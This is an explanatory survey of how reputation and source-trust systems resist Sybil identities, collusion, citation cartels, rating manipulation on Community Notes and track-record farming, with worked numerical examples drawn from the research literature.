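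Many systems require computing power or human effort from their users instead of money. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) traces this approach to a 1993 proposal to make computers solve a puzzle before sending an email, so that sending spam would take a lot of computing power. The same idea secures Bitcoin, which in May 2020 was using electricity at a rate of about 58 terawatt-hours a year, comparable to Bangladesh. CAPTCHAs, which ask users to read distorted letters or pick out pictures, take human time. By one estimate, people spent 150,000 hours a day on them in 2012. Attackers can hire workers or use software to solve CAPTCHAs instead of spending their own time, so an identity costs them only as much as the cheapest of these options.

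Gupta and colleagues think good algorithms could keep honest users' costs from rising as fast as the attacker's spending. For online reviews, they conjecture that honest costs would grow roughly with T^(2/3), where T is the attacker's rate of spending, plus an amount that depends on how often honest people post. If the attacker spent 1,000 times as much, the first part would grow about 100-fold. For systems such as blockchains, they conjecture that costs would grow roughly with the square root of T, or about 32-fold for the same increase. These are predictions of what algorithms could achieve, not measurements of existing review sites.

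A refundable deposit is easier on honest newcomers than a fee. If a site takes $46 and returns it after a year, an honest person loses only the use of the money, while a cheat may lose all of it. The deterrent depends on detection. If the site catches one fake account in ten, the expected loss is only $4.60 per account. Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating, and may take deposits from honest people by mistake. Poor newcomers may be unable to pay the deposit.

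Limits on activity burden honest users less, but they must be combined with one of these other measures. Prost suggests using reading speed, which averages about 238 words a minute. At that speed a 7,000-word paper takes 29 minutes, so a reviewer who submits an assessment after five minutes has probably not read it. But a program can wait half an hour, and an owner with 100 accounts can submit 100 assessments in that time. Prost concludes that such limits work only if identities have a cost.

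### One account per person

Proof of personhood limits each person to one account, regardless of wealth or computing power. Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss (2008) argued that people escape responsibility online mainly because they can discard accounts, not because they are anonymous. They proposed "pseudonym parties", gatherings where each person obtains one online persona through a sign-on service. Organisers can enforce the limit by holding the gatherings at the same time, since nobody can attend two at once. Participants can remain anonymous online, but anyone who is banned cannot easily return under another name.

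This scheme is close to the free but unreplaceable name that Friedman and Resnick described, and it would reduce the need to distrust newcomers. Because it requires attendance, people who are ill, live far away or cannot take time off would have trouble getting an account. Anyone relying on the scheme also has to trust its organisers, who could issue personas to people who do not exist.

An attacker can still recruit real people. The site owner in the opening example would need eleven of them, and if each rented out an account for $20, the attack would cost $220 and earn $500. Prost warns that reputation becomes a tradeable asset as soon as people can transfer names. He mentions "soulbound" tokens, digital records of a person's credentials and affiliations that the holder cannot transfer. But the holder can still give someone else a password.

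Proof of personhood also does not show who writes the posts. One language model could write for all eleven accounts even if each belonged to a different person. The method therefore limits how many machine-run accounts one owner can have, but it does not identify which accounts are machine-run.

Certifying that a real person is behind each identity works better for raters than for websites. One person may have good reasons to run a site about gardening and another about chess, while a newspaper with hundreds of employees is a single source. To count independent sources, an AI system would need to know who controls each site, and a certificate that a real person registered it doesn't show that.

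### Finding false identities from their connections

Graph methods look for false identities in the pattern of connections between accounts. They assume that an attacker can easily connect his own accounts to one another but has difficulty persuading honest people to connect to them. Only a few links, called attack edges, should then join the false accounts to the honest ones. The methods also assume that the honest accounts are well connected to one another, so that a short random walk from one can reach most of the others.

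Suppose 1,000 honest accounts have 20 links each, and 10 of these 20,000 link ends lead to the attacker's accounts. A random step from an honest account then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching the attacker. Ignoring walks that return, about 0.5% of random walks from honest accounts will have crossed after ten steps. If the attacker has 1,000 accounts, each receives on average about 1/200 as much trust as an honest account, and creating more accounts divides the same total trust among more of them.

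SybilGuard (2006) uses this idea without a central operator. Each account sends out random routes through the network and accepts another account if their routes cross. In a network with n honest accounts, it admits on the order of √n log n false identities per attack edge. Its 2008 successor, SybilLimit, reduced this to the order of log n. SybilRank (2012) is for a company that can see the whole social network it runs. The company chooses trusted seeds, spreads trust from them through short random walks and examines the lowest-ranked accounts first.

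All these guarantees depend on the number of attack edges. If the attacker in the example persuaded every honest account to accept one link from him, a walk would have a 5% chance of crossing at each step, and about 40% of walks would have crossed after ten steps. His 1,000 accounts would then average two thirds as much trust as the honest ones, and that gap is too small to separate the groups reliably.

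An attacker can get such links by having his false accounts befriend real people. Nasrulin and colleagues point out that detection works only if false identities behave differently from honest ones, and they do not always do so. Language models have probably reduced the difference, since an owner can now have many accounts hold plausible conversations with strangers before asking for a link.

Attackers can also choose where to connect. Prost cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues on attacks at the edge of a network, where honest members have few connections. A random walk rarely reaches these members even when no attacker is present, so a low score there is weak evidence that an account is false. A threshold lenient enough to include honest people on the edge also admits the false accounts beside them. Newcomers usually start on the edge and can move inwards only if established members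 agree to connect with them.

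## Collusion among separate sources

Clara and Ben each run a website that reviews vacuum cleaners. Both would pass the strictest identity check, because they are two real people with one site each. But if they have agreed to recommend the same machine, Ben's recommendation adds no evidence to Clara's. Collusion is this kind of coordination among sources that really are separate. Certificates, fees and a limit of one account per person don't prevent it, because the sources' identities are genuine even though their recommendations aren't independent.

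Suppose a system gives a machine a 10% chance of being the quietest on sale, and five sites then say that it is. Each site's claim has a likelihood ratio of 4, as in the earlier example based on Goldman's analysis. If all five tested the machine independently, the ratios multiply to 4⁵, or 1,024, and the probability rises to about 99%. If one site tested it and the other four copied the result, the combined ratio is 4 and the probability rises to only 31%. If the manufacturer paid all five to say so regardless of the truth, the probability stays at 10%. Five different people own the sites in all three cases, so a system can't tell the cases apart by checking who owns the sites.

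### Reciprocal praise and review rings

Some false agreement arises without any plan. Prost cites an analysis of eBay that found feedback overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal, and notes that fear of retaliation biases public ratings. A buyer who expects a bad rating to be returned has a reason to praise the seller or say nothing. But two satisfied traders will also praise each other, so reciprocity alone doesn't prove collusion.

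Some businesses arrange favourable reviews and citations for scientific papers. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices*, an overview in German, describes "review mills" that write fake peer-review reports so that journals publish papers without checking their quality. It also cites an analysis of 416 retracted papers, more than 90% of which came from three paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made articles. According to the overview, the three mills cited one another at a rate of over 40%.

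### Citation cartels and purchased citations

Citations are easier to study than private favours because papers list their references openly. A journal's impact factor counts citations to papers it published in the previous two years, so a few articles that cite many of those papers can raise it. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) mentions a case, discovered in 2011, in which two papers in other journals raised one journal's impact factor by 25%.

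The CIDRE algorithm searches for groups of journals that cite each other too often. Journals in the same field naturally cite each other a lot, so CIDRE first estimates how many citations to expect from each journal's field and size, and discards the links that this estimate accounts for. It then keeps the journals that give more than 15% of their excess citations to other members of the group, or receive more than 15% of their excess citations from them. It repeats this test until no more journals drop out.

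CIDRE found 184 such groups between 2010 and 2019. They matched 12 of the 22 groups that Journal Citation Reports, the annual ranking that publishes impact factors, had suspended for this behaviour. Three standard methods for finding clusters in networks matched none of the 22. But a flagged group isn't necessarily a cartel. In one group, two crystallography journals had told authors who used a popular program to cite the paper about it. Without the 594 citations from those two journals, the impact factor of the journal that published the paper would have been 22% lower.

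Clarivate, which owns the ranking, suppressed 17 impact factors in 2024, compared with four in 2023. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that four journals lost their impact factors in 2025 for citation stacking, the exchange of excessive citations between journals. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) notes that suppression does not immediately affect a journal's place in Web of Science, the company's citation database. A system that counts citations there may therefore still count the suspicious ones.

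Individual researchers can buy citations. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, invented a researcher, used ChatGPT to generate 20 papers under his name, and paid a company $300 for 50 citations to them. The citations arrived within 40 days in five papers, four of them from the same journal. Other authors seem to have bought citations in those papers too. ALPSP, a trade association for publishers, reports that paper mills increasingly sell citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50.

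These purchases can influence careers. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed staff at ten leading universities, and most respondents considered citation counts when judging candidates. Over 60% of those who did took the counts from Google Scholar. But fewer than 2% of the people contacted replied, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose finding suspicious profiles with the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a researcher at least n times. They multiply it by the share of the researcher's citations that come from those papers. Suppose someone with 50 ordinary citations buys 50 more, ten from each of five papers. The index is 5 and half of the citations come from those five papers, so the adjusted index is 2.5. No Nobel laureate in their data scored above 2, while four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5. A buyer could avoid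 detection by paying for one citation in each of 50 papers, although that would probably cost more.

Citations can still count after they are shown to have been bought. Richardson (2025) complained that Google Scholar had not removed any of the purchased citations that he and his colleagues had exposed a year earlier.

If a system lowered the score of anyone with suspicious citations, an attacker could damage a rival for a few hundred dollars. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a set of preprints plagiarised from real papers, with invented authors and many irrelevant references. The two researchers who gained most from the first of these fakes deny any involvement and say they asked for the papers' removal. Grischa Liebel, whose work was copied in one of the fakes, pointed out that someone could use such papers to discredit a colleague.

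### EigenTrust

EigenTrust (2003) is a reputation system for peer-to-peer file sharing. It limits how much trust a ring can create for itself. Each peer i counts its satisfactory dealings with peer j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones to get s_ij. It then turns these figures into shares:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

The shares add up to 1, so a peer can't increase its influence by giving a friend an enormous rating. EigenTrust then calculates a trust score t for every peer by repeating this step until the scores settle:

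t_j = (1 − a) Σ_i c_ij t_i + a p_j

A peer receives more trust from peers that are themselves trusted. In each round, the second term returns a fraction a of all trust to a few pre-trusted peers that the designer chooses. Peer j's share of that fraction is p_j, which is zero if j is not pre-trusted.

Suppose Pia is the only pre-trusted peer and trusts only Hugo. Hugo gives 90% of his trust to Pia and 10% to Max, who once served him well. Max and Mia collude by giving all their trust to each other. If a is zero, some of Hugo's trust enters the ring in every round and none comes back, so Max and Mia eventually hold all the trust in the network. If a is 0.2, a fifth of all trust goes back to Pia in each round, and the ring's share settles at about 15%.

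Max still gains from colluding, ending up with 8.4% of the trust, compared with 3.4% if he had given all his trust to Pia. Raising a to 0.5 reduces the ring's share to about 3%, but half the trust handed out in each round then goes to Pia just because the designer chose her. The defence also fails if Pia joins the ring. If no honest peer trusted Max or Mia, they would have no trust at all, but one of them can earn some by providing good files to outsiders.

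### Detecting copied claims

Truth-discovery algorithms take conflicting claims from many sources and estimate which claims are true and how accurate each source is. Some also look for copying, mainly by checking whether sources make the same mistakes. Accurate sources often agree because they are right, but sources working independently rarely make the same unusual error.

Suppose two sites each get 20% of their facts wrong, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sites work independently, the probability that they give the same wrong answer to a question is 0.2 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.004. If one copies the other 80% of the time, the probability is about 0.16. Copying therefore makes a shared error about 40 times as likely but a shared correct answer only 1.2 times as likely, so a shared correct answer does little to show whether one site copied the other.

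The algorithm proceeds in a loop:

1. It makes a first estimate of which claims are true, for instance by majority vote.
2. It uses that estimate to find errors, and the shared errors to estimate who copies whom.
3. It reduces the weight of claims that are probably copies.
4. It estimates the truth again with the new weights, and repeats the process until the results stop changing.

If four sites each copy the same fifth site 80% of the time, each copier's vote might count for 0.2, and the five sites together would have 1.8 votes instead of 5. The algorithm can go wrong at the start if copiers outnumber honest sources, because it may treat the copiers' shared errors as facts. Common misconceptions also cause false alarms about copying, since many people pick them up independently.

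Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, used identical reference lists much as others use shared errors. They collected 2,988 papers from five accounts suspected of boosting citations on ResearchGate, a site where researchers upload their work, and found 240 groups of papers with exactly the same references. One author received 224 of 436 citations from such groups. For comparison, they ran the same search on almost 35,000 physics papers and found 309 groups, most of them small. Many of these were probably false alarms, because the physics data leave out references to papers outside the collection, so two different lists can look identical.

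Language models make copying harder to detect because they can reword a text and vary its references. Liebel still traced several of the fake preprints to their originals by searching for distinctive terms that a model was unlikely to change. But sources that agree to lie about one product and otherwise work independently share no other errors, so the algorithm has almost no evidence of their collusion.

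### Paying for informative ratings

Peer prediction is meant to make honesty profitable when nobody can check the truth. It uses each person's rating to forecast somebody else's rating and pays that person according to the forecast's accuracy. The payment follows a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by stating what they believe.

Suppose half the restaurants in a town are good. A diner has a good meal 80% of the time at a good restaurant and 20% of the time at a bad one. If Ana has a good meal, there is a 68% chance that Ben will have one too. If she has a bad meal, the chance is 32%. The system converts her rating into one of these two forecasts and pays her $1 minus the squared error. After a good meal, she can expect about 78 cents for an honest rating and 65 cents for a false one, if Ben is honest.

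But if all diners agree to say "good" every time, Ben's rating will always match Ana's. She then earns about 90 cents without having to notice how her food tastes. Nobody gains by breaking the agreement, since a "bad" rating would earn only 54 cents. The agreement is therefore an equilibrium, and in this example it pays more than honest rating even though the ratings contain no information.

The Bayesian truth serum also asks people to predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

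reward = log(actual share / average predicted share)

If 30% of people name a small restaurant as the best in town and the geometric mean of the predictions for that answer was 15%, those who named it earn a positive reward. People are also paid for accurate predictions. The method relies on the assumption that people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others think it is.

If everyone agrees to give the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are equal and the reward is zero. Diners who care only about the payment would earn more if they were all honest, but the agreement is still an equilibrium. A restaurant owner could also pay them to keep to it. Prost notes that both methods assume raters do not collude.

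### Bridging and coordinated raters

Eleven real people in a group chat could raise the median rating in the earlier example just as eleven fake accounts did. On Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, contributors write short notes about misleading posts and rate how helpful each other's notes are. The system tries to discount groups like the one in the chat by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging.

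Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the algorithm, which Meta also uses. It predicts the rating r that user u gives to note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generously the user rates notes. The viewpoints of the user and the note, f_u and f_n, lie on one scale that usually corresponds to political orientation. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that viewpoint and generosity can't explain. X normally shows a note only if i_n is above 0.40.

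The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on i_n as on the viewpoints, so the algorithm tends to attribute approval to viewpoint where it can. The table gives i_n for three cases. In each, μ is 0.17, the raters are of average generosity, and their viewpoints are fixed at −0.5 or 0.5.

| Ratings | i_n |
|---|---|
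| Both sides rate the note helpful | 0.72 |
| Only one side rates it, and all find it helpful | 0.35 |
| One side finds it helpful, the other does not | 0.29 |

Only the note with support from both sides passes, and adding more supporters from one side would not change that.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested how easily a minority of raters could keep helpful notes off the site. They ran X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters coordinated to mark down helpful notes with a particular political leaning and rated everything else honestly. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they had targeted, while other notes were largely unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or preferred notes from one side, as few as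 5% could block 90% of the targeted notes.

To filter out bad raters, X's algorithm for evaluating notes ignores anyone whose ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. This worked while bad raters were rare, but once there were enough of them to change the decisions, their ratings matched the results and the filter let them through. In a separate test, the system broke when about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, even though they didn't coordinate.

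Five per cent of X's raters would be tens of thousands of people. However, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that a small group of contributors supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings, so a ring of very active raters might need fewer members. X also gives contributors a reason to predict a note's outcome instead of judging the note. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), they gain points when their ratings match a note's final status, and newcomers need enough points before they can write notes.

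Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which a group promotes a poor note. The group's accounts first rate other notes so that they appear to hold opposing views, then all approve the target. In simulations on real data from X, fewer than ten extra ratings per note lifted up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The attack could not lift any note that already scored low enough to count as "not helpful". The team estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers to verify the accounts. They assumed that one person runs every account, but ten real contributors with different politics could do the same and would already have phone numbers and convincing histories.

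Some of X's existing safeguards look for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, which makes it harder to reuse a group of accounts. A rule requiring at least four helpful ratings from each side adds little protection, because the attack produces support from both sides. X has since added a check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from a sample of contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. If the sample contained 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts instead of ten, which would cost about $3,000. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and these figures come from their cost model, not from attacks on the live site.

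Sampling works against a small ring because few of its members are likely to be in the sample. It is much less effective against the large minorities that Truong and colleagues simulated, since a random sample of raters would contain about the same proportion of colluders as the population. The researchers suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes from one political side. But the algorithm's estimates of a note's leaning become less accurate during such an attack, so X would need a way to decide which side a note is on without relying on those estimates.

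## Building a track record on easy questions

A track record is harder to fake than ratings or endorsements, because people who agree to lie for a source can't change the result of a drug trial it predicted. But sources can usually choose which questions they answer, so a source can earn an excellent record without any special knowledge by answering only easy ones. Track-record farming means doing this in order to be believed later about something else.

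One common score is beta reputation. As Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, explain, it estimates the chance that a seller will be honest from counts of past honest and dishonest sales. The same formula works for right and wrong answers. If each count starts at one, a source with s right answers and f wrong ones has an estimated reliability of

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

Suppose a system scores each source as (correct answers + 1) / (total answers + 2), so that a new source starts at 0.5. After 98 correct answers to trivial questions, such as whether Paris is in France, the source scores 0.99. A specialist who answers 98 hard questions and gets 78 right scores only 0.79. If each trivial answer costs 10 cents, the 0.99 record costs $9.80, and building it is profitable whenever one believed falsehood earns more than that.

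The falsehood lowers the score only from 0.99 to 0.98. If the system believes every source that scores at least 0.95, the farmer can tell four falsehoods without falling below that threshold. After that, the farmer can offset each new falsehood with about 19 more trivial answers.

Probability forecasts have the same problem. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.99 about events that happen 99% of the time can expect

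0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

A source that answers easy questions, saying 0.99 about events that happen 99% of the time, can expect a Brier score of about 0.01, where lower is better. An expert who says 0.8 about events that happen 80% of the time can expect 0.16. The first looks about sixteen times better, even though both state the right probability.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards a forecaster for honesty on the questions he answers, but it gives him no reason to choose hard ones. If both forecasters had to answer the same 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard, the expert would average 0.085 and the farmer, who can only say 0.5 on the hard ones, would average 0.13.

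Forecasters can also make a question easier by waiting to answer it. Whether a parliament will pass a bill by Friday is much easier to forecast on Friday morning than on Monday. A score that doesn't account for the timing of each forecast will favour people who wait.

### Honest on small matters, dishonest on large ones

A seller can build a good reputation on cheap goods and then cheat on an expensive one. Kerr and Cohen call this value imbalance, and it works wherever a system gives every sale the same weight. They tested it in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a planned attack. Buyers paid in advance and found out 14 days later whether the seller had cheated them. The buyers always reported their experiences truthfully, which should have helped the reputation systems.

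The table gives the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's. Anything above 100% means cheating paid better.

| Reputation system | Cheating at random | Honest on small sales, cheating on large ones | Honest for 45 days, then cheating for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen (buyer's own experience only) | 122% | 146% | 139% |
| Beta reputation | 63% | 126% | 59% |
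| TRAVOS (beta, own experience first) | 58% | 225% | 74% |
| Yu and Singh (own experience, then neighbours' reports) | 82% | 200% | 270% |
| Basic Trunits (trust units held as security) | 0% | 35% | 101% |

Beta reputation worked well against random cheating but not against value imbalance. TRAVOS did worse, although it uses the same formula. Kerr and Cohen think this is partly because a TRAVOS buyer with enough experience of a seller stops listening to other buyers, so he misses their warnings when the seller changes his behaviour.

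In the last column, the seller alternates between good and bad conduct. He cheats for about as long as buyers take to find out, then abandons the account and opens another. Beta reputation resisted this because buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to newcomers. An AI system may take much longer than 14 days to detect a false claim. If a drug's side effects take a year to emerge, a source can publish false claims about drugs for a year before the first one counts against it.

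These figures come from one run per system, though Kerr and Cohen say other runs gave very similar results. They guessed the attack settings and didn't tune them, so a careful attacker might earn more. They also ran several attacks at once through separate accounts, without using any information about which reputation system was in place. Cheats then earned 2.9 to 68 times as much as honest sellers, so keeping the scoring rule secret would not have stopped them.

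An attacker can buy an account that already has a good record instead of building one. Nobody would pay more than the cost of farming a similar record, and the price may be much lower, because an owner who is about to retire has no further use for his reputation. A bought account is harder to spot than a farmed one if the previous owner answered hard questions well. Attackers can also hire account holders. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, mention a market in which people could pay some users of the article site Digg to rate their articles highly. Website owners can also buy or rent a record by taking over an expired or established domain.

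### Passing a test without knowing anything

A designer could try to stop farming by making every source forecast the same hard questions and testing whether the forecasts are calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when he gives a 70% chance of rain, on 20% of the days when he gives a 20% chance, and so on.

Good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows much. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another says 50% every time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25, where lower is better.

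The second forecaster doesn't even need to know how often it rains. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, without any information about it.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) illustrates the idea with a weaker test, which only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster keeps a running total of his forecasts minus the number of wet days. He says 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever the total is negative and 0% whenever it is positive. The total is never more than 0.5 from zero. After 100 days, his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true frequency, although he has ignored everything except his own errors.

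The full calibration test checks each forecast value separately, so passing it takes a cleverer method. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) proves that such a method exists by imagining a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker", who decides each day's weather and wants the forecaster to fail.

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance. He could announce the true probability of rain each day, rounded to the nearest 10%. Over enough days, he would be calibrated to within about ten percentage points.
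2. The game lasts a fixed number of days and the forecasts come from a short list, so each player has a finite number of strategies. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to such games. If the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker, he also has a single strategy, which may involve chance, that does well against all of them.
3. The forecaster can therefore pass by using that strategy, and he doesn't need to know anything about the rainmaker.

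The second step is the surprising one, because having a good reply to each opponent doesn't usually imply having one reply that works against all of them. It does here because the forecaster chooses forecasts partly at random. If the rainmaker could predict each forecast, he could keep the day dry whenever the forecast was 50% or more and make it rain otherwise, and the forecaster would fail badly.

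Hart shows that N³ days are enough to reduce the expected calibration error to 1/N, which means 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points and a million days for an error of one point. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the first version.

The argument extends well beyond calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that if a test passes every forecaster who reports the true probabilities, then a forecaster who doesn't know them can pass it too, whatever the outcomes. The proof again relies on a minimax theorem. Reporting the true probabilities does well on the test whatever process generates the outcomes, so some single randomized strategy must do nearly as well against every such process.

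Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests that can run for as long as the tester likes, provided that the tests use only the outcomes and forecasts made so far. If such a test passes a true expert at least 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as he wants, however much data the tester collects.

These theorems cover tests that every honest expert must be able to pass, including one who truthfully says 50% before each toss of a fair coin. They don't cover a rule that requires a Brier score below 0.2, because that expert would fail it. An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing such a rule on hard questions. But whoever sets the limit has to know how hard the questions are, and a limit that suits one field will exclude good forecasters in another.

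### Ways around the theorems

Researchers have found several exceptions, one of which is to require a complete theory in advance. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a test that is unlikely to reject the truth and that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. The forecaster must state what he would forecast after every possible series of outcomes, including those that never occur. A computer program could supply all these forecasts, but a website that publishes one prediction at a time does not.

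Another exception limits which theories a forecaster may put forward. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows how a forecaster can game a test without such a limit. A test might pass a forecaster if the actual outcomes were more likely under his theory than under some benchmark. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sequences of answers. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and makes all the others slightly more likely than the benchmark does. He fails only if the sequence he picked comes true, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

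Now suppose everyone knows that the outcomes come from a coin with a fixed bias, and the forecaster must name the bias. He can no longer rule out one sequence. The test can compare him with an imaginary opponent who considers every bias equally likely. Over many tosses, a forecaster who names the true bias will almost certainly beat this opponent, while one who guesses will usually lose. The opponent's forecast is a mixture of the permitted theories, and Pomatto proves that a reliable test exists exactly when some mixture of this kind differs sufficiently from each of them.

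This solution requires the tester to be right about which theories are possible. Olszewski and Sandroni doubt that anyone can show this for inflation or economic growth. They also point out that if the tester knows the process has a simple form with a few unknown numbers, she can estimate them from the data and doesn't need the expert.

*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) relies on the limits of computers instead. It describes a test that is quick to run but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving PSPACE-hard problems, which computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve. There may therefore be a strategy for passing that no one can carry out. This result holds for a specially constructed test and a particular way of generating the data, so it doesn't guarantee that the scores in ordinary use are hard to manipulate.

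Comparing forecasters is more practical. In the example with rain every other day, the forecaster who always says 50% looks well calibrated when judged alone. But it rained every time his rival said 100%, so his 50% was badly wrong on those days. This comparison, called cross-calibration, exposes him only because the rival knows something about the weather. Pomatto notes that an earlier method for comparing two forecasters also assumed that at least one of them was informed.

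### Scoring sources against a baseline

The simplest comparison subtracts a source's Brier score from that of a baseline forecast on the same questions. Whether this stops farming depends on the baseline. A baseline of 0.5 on every question scores 0.25. The farmer beats it by 0.24 and the expert by only 0.09, so the farmer still ranks higher. If the baseline is 0.99 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones, the farmer no longer beats it, but the expert still beats it by 0.09.

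A source can still beat a careless baseline without knowing the subject. Suppose the baseline assigns a probability of 0.7 to each event in a group where 90% of the events happen, for an expected score of 0.13. Anyone who notices the pattern can forecast 0.9 instead and score 0.09. Hart describes forecasting methods that are guaranteed to improve on any other forecaster in this way, by the full amount of that forecaster's calibration error. The correction is useful, but it doesn't show that the source will be right about anything else.

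Other forecasters' scores can serve as the baseline. A designer can treat each score as the sum of two parts, one for the forecaster and one for the difficulty of the question, and estimate both from all the data. If everyone scores about 0.01 on a question, it was easy, and a score of 0.01 earns no credit. If others average 0.22 on a question and the expert scores 0.16, he gets credit for the 0.06 difference. Some people must answer both easy and hard questions, since otherwise the designer can't tell whether bad scores come from poor forecasters or hard questions.

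The farmer can attack this adjustment by making easy questions look hard. Suppose ten people say 0.99 about an event that is 99% certain, and the farmer adds ten Sybil identities that all say 0.01. Each Sybil's expected score is 0.97, which raises the average score from 0.01 to 0.49. The farmer's own forecast of 0.99 now seems to beat the crowd by 0.48, eight times the expert's margin. Using the median instead of the average would help as long as honest forecasters were in the majority.

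Compulsory question sets stop sources from choosing which questions to answer and make their scores directly comparable. But they suit forecasters better than most other sources, because nobody can make a website publish on a fixed list of topics. A cancer specialist who has to predict football results will also look worse than a generalist, despite being the better source on cancer. Whoever writes the list decides what counts as knowledge, and a list full of easy questions would give good and bad forecasters similar scores.

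### Decay and stakes

Decay gives old results less weight, so a source can't rely on them indefinitely. Prost notes that beta reputation includes a "forgetting factor" for this purpose. Suppose the system multiplies both counts by 0.9 before adding each new answer. A source's count of successes then never exceeds 10, and its score never exceeds 0.917, however many correct answers it gives. One falsehood lowers that score to 0.833, a much bigger drop than before, but 22 correct trivial answers undo about nine tenths of the damage. Decay therefore makes a bought or abandoned record less valuable, but it also makes it easier to alternate between truth and lies.

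The system could punish failures more heavily than it rewards successes. If each failure counted as 50, the farmer's first falsehood would cut his score from 0.99 to 0.66. But the score of the specialist with 78 right answers and 20 honest mistakes would fall to 0.07. Heavy penalties make sense only if the system can tell a lie from a mistake, or if it compares the source with others who faced equally hard questions. They also do little against offenders who can open new accounts for free.

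Stakes address value imbalance more directly. In Basic Trunits, a seller needs a number of trust units that depends on the price of the sale, and the operator holds them until the buyer reports back. An honest seller gets them back with a few more, and a cheat loses them. Selling a hundred cheap items therefore doesn't earn enough trust to sell a car. In the simulations, cheats who used value imbalance made only 35% of an honest seller's profit under this system.

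The system has other weaknesses. New sellers need a starting allowance of units, and cheats who repeatedly opened new accounts to spend it earned 292% of an honest seller's profit. An established seller may also earn more units than his normal business needs, and he can cheat with the surplus without losing anything.

Stakes are harder to apply to claims than to sales, because a claim has no price and an AI system would have to estimate what somebody stands to gain if users believe it. Someone must also decide whether the claim was true. Prost's design lets researchers stake reputation on their assessments of papers, but in his simulations the system could rarely settle criticism because the necessary evidence was usually unavailable.

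### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, introduced in 2007, lets a source have influence only to the extent that it has improved on predictions the system had already made. They designed it for systems that recommend items such as films or books. When a rater rates an item, the system records how much the rating changes its prediction for a user. If that user later rates the same item, the system can tell whether the change made the prediction better or worse.

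Each rater starts with a small allowance of c/n. Helpful ratings increase it and harmful ones reduce it. The system scales down each new rating so that the harm it could do never exceeds the rater's remaining allowance. An attacker with up to n identities can therefore do at most c of net damage in total, however many items they rate. This limit holds regardless of how many raters are honest, but it requires some mild technical assumptions about the attack.

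Trivial answers earn nothing if the system already predicts them. Suppose damage means added squared error, c is 1 and n is 100, so that each source starts with 0.01. For simplicity, let the system move its prediction towards the source's forecast by a fraction equal to the allowance, up to a maximum of 1. Three sources would fare as follows:

- A farmer says 0.99 when the system already says 0.99. The prediction doesn't move, and his allowance stays at 0.01.
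- An expert says 0.8 when the system says 0.5 and is right 80% of the time. His allowance at first grows by about 30% with each right answer and shrinks by about 30% with each wrong one, which makes an average growth of roughly 15% per question. He needs about 40 questions to gain full influence.
- Someone who guesses in the same confident way is right half the time. His allowance shrinks by about 5% per question.

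The defence loses some information because the expert's first 40 answers count for less than they should. This loss rises slowly as the defence covers more identities, because the allowance grows by a percentage. Protecting against 10,000 identities instead of 100 would make the starting allowance 100 times smaller, but the expert would need only about 75 questions, instead of 40, before its answers counted fully.

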